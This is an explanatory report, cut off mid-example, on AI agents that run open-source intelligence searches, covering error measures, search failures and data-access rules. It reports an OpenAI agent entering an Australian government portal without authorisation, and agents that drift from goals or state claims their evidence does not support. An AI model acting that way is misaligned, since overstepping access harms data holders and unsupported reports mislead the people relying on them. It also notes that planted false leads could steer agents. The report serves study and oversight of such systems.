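# AI agents that run their own open-source intelligence searches: how they work, how they err and how people can check them

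## Open-source intelligence and what changes when an agent runs the search

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence produced from information anyone can lawfully read or buy, such as news reports, social media posts, company registers and commercial satellite images. Spy agencies, police forces, companies and journalists use it. The official US definition appears in *The INT of First Resort* (2024), a strategy from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 US intelligence organisations. Under this definition, the information must come exclusively from public or commercial sources and address a specific priority, requirement or gap.

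The second condition is important but easy to overlook. A post complaining about the queue for a festival's car park is public information, but it becomes intelligence only if it helps to answer a question that somebody responsible for the festival has asked. That question is the requirement, and analysts judge everything they find against it.

Until recently, a person typed the searches. Now someone can give a goal to a software agent built on a language model, and the agent works out the searches, reads the results and reports what it takes to be important. The agent therefore makes many small decisions that people used to make and mostly didn't write down.

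### From requirement to report

US intelligence agencies describe their work as a cycle of six steps in their public guide, *How the IC Works* ("IC" stands for Intelligence Community). In planning, policymakers choose the priorities, and coordinators turn these into information requirements. Collection brings in raw material, and processing makes it usable, for instance by translating it. In analysis, people evaluate the material, add context and write up their judgements. Dissemination delivers the product to those who will act on it. Evaluation is listed last but in practice runs alongside all the other steps. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 74 studies, divides the OSINT version of the cycle more finely, making verification against other sources a separate stage between analysis and reporting.

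When an analyst does the searching, the decision-maker sets the question and decides what to do about the answer. The analyst decides nearly everything in between, including which site to open first, which words to try and in which language, whether the third page of results is worth reading, and whether to trust an anonymous account. Analysts also feed new questions back to the start of the cycle when they notice a gap.

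Few of these decisions leave a trace. When an analyst rejects a post by scrolling past it, nothing records the rejection. The finished report is not much help either. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, a Cipher Brief opinion piece on AI and analysis, points out that the alternative hypotheses and source biases an analyst weighed "do not travel with the document".

Open-source intelligence has always relied on delegation. *AI and Expertise*, written under the pen name Martin for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, defines intelligence itself as delegation, in which decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" because they cannot personally attend a foreign government's deliberations or watch a missile site. An agent adds a second layer of delegation, because the analyst now relies on software for part of the search.

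### What an agent does

An agent is a language model that chooses its own next step. It starts with a goal and some tools, typically a search engine and a way to open pages. The model writes brief reasoning about what information it needs, calls a tool, reads the result, and reasons again using that result. This loop repeats until the model judges that it has met the goal or reaches a limit that a person set. Palmieri and colleagues trace the OSINT versions of this loop to a method called ReAct, short for "reason and act".

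Published OSINT agents often have more specialised tools. One system from 2025, which three of the survey's authors helped build, connects a model to Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet, and to Maltego, which maps relationships between people, organisations and accounts. Another, by Shen and colleagues at Tsinghua University, keeps a database of the people and organisations it has found, and the model checks its draft against this database before finishing.

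In an invented example, a city's safety team gives an agent the goal of warning them about credible threats to a public festival over the next 72 hours. The agent reasons that local people may not use the festival's official name, so it searches for nicknames. One of these leads to a forum thread in which someone promises to blow the roof off on Saturday night. The agent searches for the username, finds that its owner drums for a band on the programme, drops the thread and moves on to another site.

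Nobody on the team asked about nicknames or drummers. Unless someone reads the search log, the ordered record of the agent's reasoning, queries, pages and results, nobody will learn that the thread existed. Even this short run contains all the decisions that used to belong to the analyst:

| Decision | Analyst types the queries | Agent has the goal | At the festival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to look | Picks sites and databases | Picks among the tools and sites it can reach | Opens a local forum, skips a video platform |
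| What to ask next | Rewords the query after reading results | Writes each query from the last result | Tries a nickname, then a username |
| What to keep | Saves some items, scrolls past others | Keeps or drops each item it reads | Drops the drummer's thread |
| Whom to believe | Weighs the source, perhaps phones someone | Infers reliability from the page and from other pages | Trusts the band's programme entry |
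| When to stop | Runs out of leads or out of shift | Judges the goal met, or reaches its limit | Leaves the forum after one thread |
| When to raise an alarm | Rings the duty officer | Sends an alert when an item passes a threshold | Stays silent |

The safety team still writes the goal and decides whether to close a gate. It may also set the agent's budget, its tools and the threshold, which is the score above which an alert goes out. But the goal doesn't define "credible". A human analyst would probably ask the head of the safety team what the word covers. An agent can ask too, if its designers allowed for that. Otherwise it decides for itself, post by post, what counts as credible.

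### Three ways to watch the same festival

The oldest automatic method is a saved keyword search. The team stores a rule, such as the festival's name together with "bomb", "gun" or "attack", and the software forwards every match. This rule will forward a review that praises a guitarist's attack and miss a threat written in Portuguese, but anyone who reads the rule can see why it makes both mistakes.

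An assistant answers one question at a time. An analyst asks what people are posting about the festival's north gate, reads the summary, and decides what to ask next. The CIA's Osiris platform fits this description. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, it uses language models to summarise large volumes of open-source data and supports analysts through a chatbot. A summary can omit or invent information, but the analyst still chooses each question and has a chance to notice when an answer seems inadequate.

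An agent on continuous watch works through the night without waiting for questions and, unlike a stored rule, can follow a lead that nobody foresaw. But the team now relies mostly on the agent's alerts for its information. If eight hours pass without one, the staff on duty cannot tell whether nobody is threatening the festival or the agent has spent the night on the wrong forum.

Keyword search, assistants and agents overlap in real products. An agent may begin with an ordinary keyword search, and an assistant may run a dozen searches to produce a single answer. For checking the work, the important difference is how many steps the system takes before a person looks.

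### Counting the errors

Suppose the festival agent reads 10,000 posts in its 72 hours, and ten of them come from people who intend harm. These numbers are invented too.

| | Agent sends an alert | Agent stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- **Recall** is the share of real threats that the agent finds: 8 of 10, or 80%.
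- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are right: 8 of 108, or about 7%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless posts that set off an alert anyway: 100 of 9,990, or about 1%.
- The **base rate** is how common real threats are among everything examined: 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%.

It is easy to confuse precision with the false positive rate, since both concern false alarms. Here a false positive rate of 1% goes together with a 93% chance that any given alert is wrong. The reason is the base rate. Harmless posts outnumber threats by 999 to 1, so even a small share of them swamps the real ones. Writing *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate:

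precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If real threats were ten times as common, the same agent with the same *r* and *f* would reach a precision of about 45%. Precision measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to precision in another where threats are rarer. Accuracy, the share of posts that the agent handles correctly, is an even worse guide, because an agent that never sent an alert would score 99.9%, while this one scores 99.0%.

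The table measures recall only over the posts that the agent opened, and the agent chose its own sources. If five more people made real threats in a public chat group that it never visited, then it found 8 of 15, and recall for the festival as a whole drops to 53%, but the team would see no change on its screen.

### Who uses such systems in 2026

The CIA has said more publicly about its use of AI than the other large users. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and that it had run more than 300 AI projects the year before. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reported that Ellis also described AI "coworkers" that the agency plans to build into its analysis software. These would help draft key judgements, compare drafts with the agency's standards for sound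 analysis, and flag trends for people to examine. He said the software would not do analysts' thinking for them, but within a decade the agency plans for officers to manage teams of agents and to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

*CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that the CIA cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists.

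*Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (Collins, 2026) reports that Osiris is already in use across all 18 agencies. The article comes from a trade outlet and promotes a conference with panels on agents, so its account of what proponents expect deserves somewhat less weight. It also cites an earlier success, Operation Sable Spear, which in 2019 used AI to go through unclassified data and identify companies and people involved in trafficking Chinese fentanyl.

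These reports show use and intention, not that the systems work well. Most of the systems they describe also do less than the festival agent. Osiris is an assistant, and the coworkers will edit, sort and flag. An agent that watches the open internet by itself and decides what counts as a threat is closer to what Ellis expects within ten years than to what Ellis announced in April.

The best-studied use in the private sector is cyber threat intelligence, which involves gathering reports about hackers, their tools and their targets so that organisations can defend themselves. Security vendors sell agents for this work and advertise the hours they save. Hours saved don't measure how many threats an agent missed, which requires comparing its output with known answers or expert judgement.

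Two such comparisons in the survey by Palmieri and colleagues reached opposite results. On CyberMetric, a test of 2,000 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, GPT-4o scored 91.25%, while 30 human experts averaged 72.24%. CyberThreat-Eval, by researchers at Microsoft and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested models on the daily work of threat analysts. Models had to sort 488 articles by relevance, search further through 55 web addresses, and draft reports for experts to judge. They sorted the articles adequately but did worse as the task moved towards drafting, and none produced acceptable reports when they had to identify which of several similar groups had carried out an attack.

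Both tests used GPT-4-class models, which are long out of date, and Palmieri and colleagues caution that newer models may have surpassed the results they collected. CyberThreat-Eval therefore doesn't show the limit of what a model can do in December 2026. The contrast between the tests holds up better, since for any model, a high score on questions with one right answer is weak evidence about open-ended work.

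### What researchers have measured, and what they have not

Palmieri and colleagues finished their survey in July 2026. Its count of 74 studies somewhat overstates the amount of research in the field. Of these, 14 concern unrelated subjects such as quantum computing and surgery, eight are general background on language models, and the survey sets four more aside. Palmieri and colleagues coded the remaining 48 in full. Only four of the 74 count as work on agents, and one of those is mainly an argument for human checkpoints.

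The paper then sorts the core studies by the main stage of OSINT work they address, counting some under several stages. Collection has 14 studies, analysis 12, processing and verification six each, and reporting five. Enrichment (adding context to the collected material), decision support and human review have four each, and dissemination has two. Researchers have worked much more on producing intelligence than on checking it, and the counts understate this gap because only two of the six verification studies offer a technical way to verify information.

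The evidence is thinnest on fabrication, which the field calls hallucination, where a model states something that its sources do not support. More than twenty of the studies name this as a worry, but only one measured how often it happens in the final output of an OSINT system working on OSINT data. The rate was 4%.

That figure comes from a 2025 bachelor's thesis by Allam at LUISS University in Rome. The system gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, a purpose-built collection of documents to draw on. It scored 92% for factual accuracy and 96% for citation accuracy, and it failed to complete 11% of its tasks. The documents were private and hand-picked, so nobody can repeat the test, and they contained no falsehoods planted to mislead the system. Palmieri and colleagues treat the 4% as a minimum under favourable conditions. The system retrieved passages from a fixed collection and answered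 from them, so it was not an agent in the sense used here. The survey found no such measurement for an agent that picks its own sources on the open web.

The survey has its own weaknesses. One person selected and coded the studies, from a collection that the authors put together by expert judgement rather than through a repeatable search. One of its four case studies is the agent that three of the authors helped to build. They call it the most complete demonstration of its kind, though they also criticise it for undisclosed test tasks and for the absence of any hostile material. The survey's "only one measurement" should be read as one among the studies they collected. A company may well hold better numbers that it has not published.

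### The case for delegating, and the case for keeping analysts responsible

The main argument for handing the search to an agent is volume. At the festival, 10,000 posts in 72 hours means reading one every 26 seconds, day and night, without stopping to follow up any leads. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), by a retired CIA officer and two strategists at the agency, argues more generally that the traditional intelligence cycle was not designed for today's quantity of data or for the need to respond at once. It proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time, and that officers move from gathering material by hand to overseeing AI and verifying its output. It acknowledges that this plan depends on substantial further advances in AI.

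ODNI sees generative AI as a way to summarise large amounts of text quickly and pick out common themes, and it counts language technologies among the tools already in use. Such tools would appeal to a city whose visitors post in a dozen languages that nobody on the safety team reads. But the published evidence is weakest here, since none of the 74 studies tested language models on OSINT in languages other than English at any scale.

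An agent can also log every query and every page it visits, whereas human searching leaves almost no record. The Cipher Brief piece describes a future in which the main product of analysis is a searchable, auditable log of the reasoning. If analysts read such logs, a delegated search could be easier to inspect than the human search it replaced.

Palmieri and colleagues argue against full delegation on the grounds that systems' capabilities have grown faster than efforts to test them. The agents in their survey faced only honest material, although the open web also contains plenty of dishonest material. ODNI had already raised two of the same concerns in 2024, about the provenance of open-source information (where a claim came from and who passed it on) and about fabrication by generative AI. Palmieri and colleagues recommend that models collect and sort material and do preliminary analysis,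 while analysts remain responsible for verification, reports and advice to decision-makers.

That seems a sensible reading of the evidence, though it is presented as an inference, not a tested result. None of the agent studies measured whether human oversight works, and people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it.

The division also has a gap, at least if verification means checking what the agent reports. At the festival, 108 alerts over 72 hours is one every 40 minutes, which a small team could manage. An analyst who investigates every alert will rule out the 100 false alarms and confirm the eight real threats, but will miss the two threats that the agent read and dropped and the five in the chat group it never opened.

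## How an agent turns a goal into a search

The festival agent missed the five threats in the chat group because none of its queries led there. This section explains how the agent turned a one-sentence goal into those queries.

### From one sentence to a list of queries

"Warn us about credible threats to the festival over the next 72 hours" makes a poor search query, so the agent first splits the goal into smaller questions. These might include whether anyone has mentioned a weapon together with the festival, who holds a grudge against the organisers, and whether anybody is planning to block the access roads. The agent picks one question and writes a query for it. The search engine returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet, usually a sentence or two from the page. The agent opens some of the results, revises its questions based on what it found, and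 searches again.

Agents differ in how much they plan before searching. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Salesforce that first writes an outline of sub-questions and checks it for gaps. The outline comes before any searching because early results can pull a search towards whatever is easy to find. A planner then turns the outline into steps, runs the independent ones in parallel, and compares the results with the outline after each round, adding steps where something is missing. Simpler agents have no outline and choose each query after seeing the results of the last one.

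Agents also open few of the pages they find. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) studied six agents on 830 hard questions. The agents ran a median of 14 to 33 searches per question but opened only one to three pages, and search snippets made up 66–85% of the text the models worked from. An agent is therefore likely to miss a threat in the fortieth reply of a forum thread unless that reply appears in the search snippet.

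### The loop in symbols

In the notation of Liu and Zhu, with *W* for the world outside the model, step *t* of the loop looks like this:

*h*ₜ = (*q*, τ₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, τₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)

(τₜ, *a*ₜ) ~ π(· | *h*ₜ)

*o*ₜ = *W*(*a*ₜ)

- *q* is the goal as the user wrote it.
- *h*ₜ is the history, which holds the goal and all the reasoning, actions and results before step *t*.
- τₜ is the reasoning that the model writes at step *t*.
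- *a*ₜ is the action. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, allow three actions: search, fetch a page, or stop.
- *o*ₜ is the observation, meaning whatever the action brings back, such as a list of results or the text of a page.
- π is the policy, which is the language model treated as a rule that gives every possible next move a probability. The dot stands for those moves, the bar means "given", and ~ means that the agent draws one move at random according to the probabilities.

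*DRNOISE* (2026) adds a budget *B*, the largest number of searches the agent may run before it has to stop.

The agent draws its moves at random, so the same goal can produce a different first query each time. That difference persists because every later move depends on *h*ₜ, which contains the first query's results. *W* is unstable too. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes sending 100 queries to Google twice. The results differed noticeably even when the two requests were sent almost together, and differed more when they were sent a week apart.

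### Two searches of the same festival

Here are two invented runs of the festival agent. They have the same goal and the same sub-questions, but start from different first queries.

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| First query | The festival's official name and "threat" | The festival's nickname and "ripped off" |
| Page opened | A newspaper story about residents who threaten to sue over noise | A forum thread where food traders complain about losing their pitches |
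| Next query | The name of the residents' group | The username of the angriest trader |
| What turns up | A plan to sit down in the access road on Friday | The trader still has a vehicle pass and has asked when the generators get refuelled |
| Next query | The group's name and "violence", which finds nothing | The trader's van and the festival site, which finds a photo of the north gate |
| Report | A peaceful protest may delay traffic; no credible threat of violence | One person with a grudge, a pass and an interest in the fuel supply |

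Each step in both runs is reasonable. The searches in Run A led towards the newspaper because journalists use the word "threat" far more often than people who make threats do. The searches in Run B turned up nothing about the protest, which could hold up an ambulance. A duty officer who reads only one of the reports has no reason to suspect that the agent could have produced the other.

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) measured how much an agent's results vary between runs by asking an agent at Adobe 739 questions about software products, ten times each. The agent found the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but found it all ten times for only 50.9%. For nearly one question in five, success therefore depended on the run. The researchers then compared pairs of runs that ended in different answers and looked for the first step where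 they differed. In 43.9% of the pairs, that step was a search. The most common difference, found in 20.1% of the pairs, was how many searches the agent launched at once in the first round.

These results come from one system searching one fixed collection of documents, and the exact shares depend on the team's cut-offs for counting two steps as different. But runs should be more alike on a fixed collection than on the open web. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that small early differences grow as runs get longer, so repeated runs of a 72-hour watch may differ more than short runs do.

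The order of search results also affects which answer an agent adopts, even when the results are identical. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on small fictional worlds with known answers. The first page of results contained one document that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer and one that was neutral. Placing the document that supported the wrong answer above the one that supported the right answer had a clear effect on nine models, which adopted the wrong answer 7.6 to 66 percentage points more often. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten.

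Opus 5's results suggest why. When the wrong document was the top result, Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right document, but it did in 43% of the trials where it didn't open it. The agents in this test had only three tool calls, and most documents were a sentence or two long, so the effect will probably differ in size in a real watch. The same mechanism could still operate there, because a watch agent also leaves most results unopened.

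Following a dead end can also make an agent less likely to change direction later. Xiao and Yu gave some agents a history of ten fruitless steps along a wrong trail, and others an equally long but neutral history. The model Qwen3-Next later switched to a productive line of search in 87% of cases after the neutral history, but in only 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models switched less often after the dead end, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and one didn't change. After an hour spent on the drummer, the festival agent may be less likely to look elsewhere, and someone could exploit that by planting a false lead.

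### An easier goal in place of the real one

*FORT-Searcher* (2026) treats a question as a set of constraints, and the answer as whatever satisfies all of them. Sometimes a few constraints are enough to identify the answer, so the agent can skip the rest. On a quiz question this shortcut does no harm, because the answer is still right.

"Credible threat to the festival in the next 72 hours" also breaks into constraints. The person must mean the threat, be able to carry it out, be targeting this festival, and plan to act within three days. An agent can check the last two with a keyword and a date, but the first two need real investigation. If it checks only the last two, it is searching for people who used violent words near the festival's name rather than people who are dangerous, but its report will still be titled "credible threats".

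Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 check 100 finished reports from Open Deep Research, an open-source research agent, for this kind of drift. It judged that 51 had wandered from the goal. They attributed this to accumulated material crowding out the original instruction. A second agent drifted in only 7 of 100 reports, but 80 of its reports contained claims that its evidence didn't support. The figures are rough because the two agents ran on different models and the judge was itself a model, but they suggest that an agent may stick to its assignment by making things up.

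The substitution is easier to see in *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), because some of its tasks required a table with set columns. Gemini Deep Research got the format right in only ten of 18 tasks, and in one documented failure an agent dropped required fields and supplied a simpler summary table. Nobody gave the festival agent a list of criteria for "credible", so readers can't see which ones it left out.

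Writing the columns first seems to help. The Salesforce system scored 4.31 on a five-point scale for how fully a report covered 124 questions that matter to sales staff, while a version without the outline scored 3.80.

### Searching for support

An agent can keep the right goal and still search only for evidence that fits its first guess. The classic demonstration of this in people is a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants were told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, which they had to discover by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" will tend to try 8, 10, 12, hear "yes", and become more confident. The rule was any three rising numbers, so only a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1, 7, 30, could reveal the mistake.

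*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on a version of this game, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. Qwen3-32B with reasoning proposed about seven triples that fitted its current guess for every one that didn't, and found the rule in 41% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed about three that fitted for every two that didn't, and found the rule in 73%. Instructions borrowed from psychology, such as proposing the opposite of the last example, raised average success from 42% to 56% among the six models with extended reasoning. One of the instructions lowered success for some models without it.

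These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a number game differs from web search, but the same habit appears in search too. Tang and colleagues describe a "guess-and-verify" pattern, in which an agent guesses the answer from what the model already contains and then searches mainly to check the guess. This can lead to wrong answers, as in a case from Liu and Zhu where the question described Idaho through several clues and asked for the state's bird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the remaining clues, and answered with a Himalayan pheasant. Kimi K2.6 went through the candidate states one at a time and answered correctly with almost the same number of searches.

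A guess can also come from the user. Xiao and Yu added a sentence to some questions in which the user names a wrong answer, admits to being unsure and asks the agent to check. Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 points in six of the nine models they could compare. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect. The six went wrong at different stages:

- The two GPT-5.6 models wrote queries that brought back less of the contrary evidence.
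- Qwen3-Next mostly saw the contrary evidence in its results but opened it less often.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 usually opened it and still got the answer wrong.

Telling agents to search for evidence against their leading guess had mixed results. It raised accuracy by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next, but MiniMax M2.5 opened more contrary evidence and became 10.5 points less accurate. A high count of opposing pages in a log therefore doesn't prove that the search was fair.

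This may not all be confirmation bias. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the agents came up with the first guess themselves, so some of the damage may come from deference to the user. Either way, if the festival team's goal mentions that "we're mainly worried about the residents' group", the agent may spend its budget on the residents. A search for "residents' group" and "violence" can clear the group if it finds nothing, but it won't turn up the trader.

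### Six agents and 830 questions

Liu and Zhu's August 2026 study is the most detailed account of where such searches fail. Its six agents all used the same search tool on the same collection of about 100,000 documents. For each question, people had marked which documents were relevant and which contained enough to work out the answer (the "key documents" below).

| Agent | Correct answers | Key documents found | Median searches | Ended without an answer |
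|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 | 12.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 | 0.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 | 9.8% |

Of the six agents, the weakest searched the most and the strongest searched the least. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of relevant documents found, but six agents are too few to rely on that figure. Comparing agents on the same question is more convincing. On 366 questions, some agents found a key document and others didn't. The agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't.

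About half of the relevant documents that the agents found in 25 searches came from the first five. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches added nothing new, and runs that ended in a wrong answer were roughly two to three times as long as correct ones. The extra length is probably more a result of failure than a cause, because an agent that hasn't found the answer keeps searching.

Five of the six agents found no key document in 51.6–64.1% of their errors. The exception was Kimi K2.6, which had found at least one in 52.0% of its errors. Most of the searches that found no key document didn't find even a loosely relevant one, so the agent was searching in the wrong area. All the agents used the same search tool, so the differences between them must come from their queries. A smaller test of four of the agents on the live web, with 200 questions, showed the same pattern, and missing evidence accounted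 for 68–88% of errors.

Systems that searched more did better in Tang and colleagues' study, which seems to contradict this. But some systems in the study made fewer than two searches per question. More searching probably helps a great deal between two searches and fifteen, but not between fifteen and thirty if the extra searches are along the same lines.

All 830 questions have a known answer, unlike a threat watch, and this difference affects the agent's instructions as well as its scoring. *SearchSwarm* (2026) reproduces instructions that direct one search agent to "find the unique answer" and guarantee that one exists. This suits questions with a single answer, but the festival may face no threats or several, and the same instructions could lead an agent to keep searching until something looks like a threat. Nobody has marked the relevant posts in advance, so nobody can work out from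 the log alone what share of the evidence the agent found.

### Knowing when to stop

Throughout a 72-hour watch, the agent has to decide when to drop a lead, when to leave a site, and when it has searched enough of the web to report no notable activity.

Some agents stop searching too soon. Yu and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on four sets of about 100 questions each, and it stopped too early on 20 to 75 questions per set. On the same questions, MiroThinker-30B rarely stopped early but wrote many useless queries. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier result in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, answered without enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

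Other agents stop because a search came back empty. Tang and colleagues saw agents treat the lack of an immediate match as proof that the thing didn't exist. Search tools encourage this because they tend to fail without an error message, and, as *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) notes, agents treat an empty result as data. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes giving every required piece of evidence one of four statuses. At the festival they might look like this:

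| Status | What happened | What the agent can honestly report |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The forum search returned a post about the north gate | The post |
| Empty match | The forum search worked and found nothing | No match on this forum for these words |
| Lookup error | The video platform refused the request | The platform is unchecked |
| Stale | The only copy of the page is a week old | No current information |

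Even a search that finds no match seldom justifies a plain "no". *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) argues that absence supports a "no" only if the evidence is complete for the scope it covers and that scope includes everything the question asks about. The full index of a conference can show that no paper had a certain title, but the top 20 results of a keyword search cannot. Min and colleagues tested models from three families and found that they often treated partial evidence as if it covered the whole question. Web search results are nearly always partial, and limits on access make them more so. "No threats found" therefore means only that the agent found none in the places it searched with the words it used.

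Agents can also make the opposite mistake and keep searching when it no longer helps. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that could break and return irrelevant text. When asked about individual results from the broken tool, the agents called them useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer in at most 7% of cases and otherwise mostly kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

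### Stopping rules and what they achieve

Telling an agent about its limits doesn't fix this. When Zhang and colleagues stated the budget in the prompt, smaller models waited until the last permitted action to answer, and when the budget doubled, they waited twice as long and did no better. When the prompt included a stopping rule, models followed it only partly, if at all. Enforcement by the surrounding software worked. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the software removed every option except answering. This raised success with a broken tool for every model, and Claude Haiku 4.5's average across working and broken conditions rose from 50.1% to 59.8%.

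That rule makes sense for a quiz, because the model may have memorised the answer, but less sense for a threat watch, where no model can have memorised what someone posted this morning. *RIVO* (2026) separates two judgements that fit the festival better: whether the evidence is sufficient and, if it isn't, whether the current direction is still worth pursuing. After five useless results from a forum, the agent would then move to another site, and the report would list the forum as a gap.

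Rules based on sufficient evidence specify in advance what the agent must know before it may stop. In the Salesforce system, each agent writes such criteria for its own step and checks them as it goes. Choubey and colleagues removed the criteria and reran the system on ten customer reports. Searches fell from 417 to 288 per report, the coverage score fell from 4.31 to 4.02, and the share of questions with a detailed, usable answer fell from 82% to 74%. Part of the benefit may come from searching more, since nobody tested a version that made as many searches without the criteria.

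*HALT* (2026) applies a similar idea from outside the agent by checking whether the retrieved evidence covers what the question needs. On three sets of questions, a small search agent stopped by itself without meeting that standard 51%, 64% and 79% of the time. An outside check can also make an agent keep searching after its first plausible result. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes a run in which a supervising loop rejected a result that looked finished and forced another pass. After that pass, the agent kept its original baseline rather than producing a new finding for its own sake.

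A fixed cap on searches is cruder but easy to apply. Liu and Zhu estimate that stopping after 20 searches would have kept 86–92% of each agent's correct answers, assuming the agent would have given the same answer at that point. Whether losing the other 8–14% matters depends on the job. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a casual chat can stop early, while legal research demands exhaustive coverage. A threat watch is closer to legal research, although time spent on a finished lead is taken from other leads.

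For the festival, a workable rule could require the agent to search for both the official name and the nickname on every listed site, in every listed language, and to record the status of each attempt. The agent could leave a site after two reworded queries in a row found nothing new. The sweep would end when the agent had worked through the list, whether or not it had found a threat, and the officer on duty could see which searches had found nothing and which had not been run. The agent would still miss the threats in the chat group if nobody had listed that group.

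## Where the agent may look: public, restricted and personal data

Listing the chat group wouldn't settle whether the agent may read it. If an administrator has to admit each member, the city may have no right to enter the group, which contains five of the festival's 15 threats. Without that right, even a perfect agent could lawfully find only the other ten.

### Five kinds of "public"

People use "publicly available" for sources that call for very different treatment:

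| Source | At the festival | What a careful analyst does | What the agent needs as a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open page | A forum thread that anyone can read | Reads it | Read it, within the site's limits on automated visitors |
| Page behind a login | The food traders' members-only group | Asks whether the team may hold an account, and in whose name | Use only accounts that the team has supplied; never register a new one |
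| Bought data | A data broker's file of phone locations around the site | Asks a lawyer and whoever holds the budget | Buy and query nothing without approval |
| Leaked data | A stolen ticketing database, reposted on an open forum | Stops and asks | Don't open it; pass the address to a person |
| Page exposed by mistake | The guards' rota, in a folder that the organiser forgot to lock | Closes it and tells the organiser | Stop, save nothing, notify a person |

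Experienced analysts make most of these distinctions by habit, using cues such as a "confidential" heading or an oddly complete list of customers. An agent's model receives both a stolen database and a newspaper story as text. It may notice the same cues, but nothing in the search loop forces the agent to act on them.

The categories also overlap. The reposted ticketing database is leaked data on an open page, so a rule based only on web addresses would allow it. The team needs a second rule about where data originally came from, which is harder to enforce because the page may not name the source.

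In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation.

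Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) that the agents did not reach individuals' medical records. Much of the criticism has concerned delays in reporting the breach. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August but didn't tell the responsible agency until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff took a day and a half to notice the email, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. The public learned of the breach in late September, when the prime minister told reporters that an agent had "infiltrated" the site, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026).

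The official inquiry by the prime minister's department (PM&C), *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's own procedures were not designed for incidents of this kind, and recommended that the government consider mandatory deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents. In November the government announced that it would set up an AI safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026). It plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

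The agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have, so the incident is weak evidence about how often a commercial product would do the same. But PM&C notes that OpenAI and Anthropic later revealed comparable incidents outside Australia. The research task was also very innocuous, so a team can't assume that an agent with a harmless goal will use only harmless methods.

### How harmless facts add up to a name

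Staying on open pages doesn't remove the privacy problem. Suppose an anonymous forum user mentions working at a hospital in one post, training for triathlons in another and living in a particular suburb in a third. In a city of 400,000, if one person in 50 works at a hospital, one in 200 does triathlons and one in 100 lives in that suburb, the expected number of people who fit all three is

400,000 × 1/50 × 1/200 × 1/100 = 0.4

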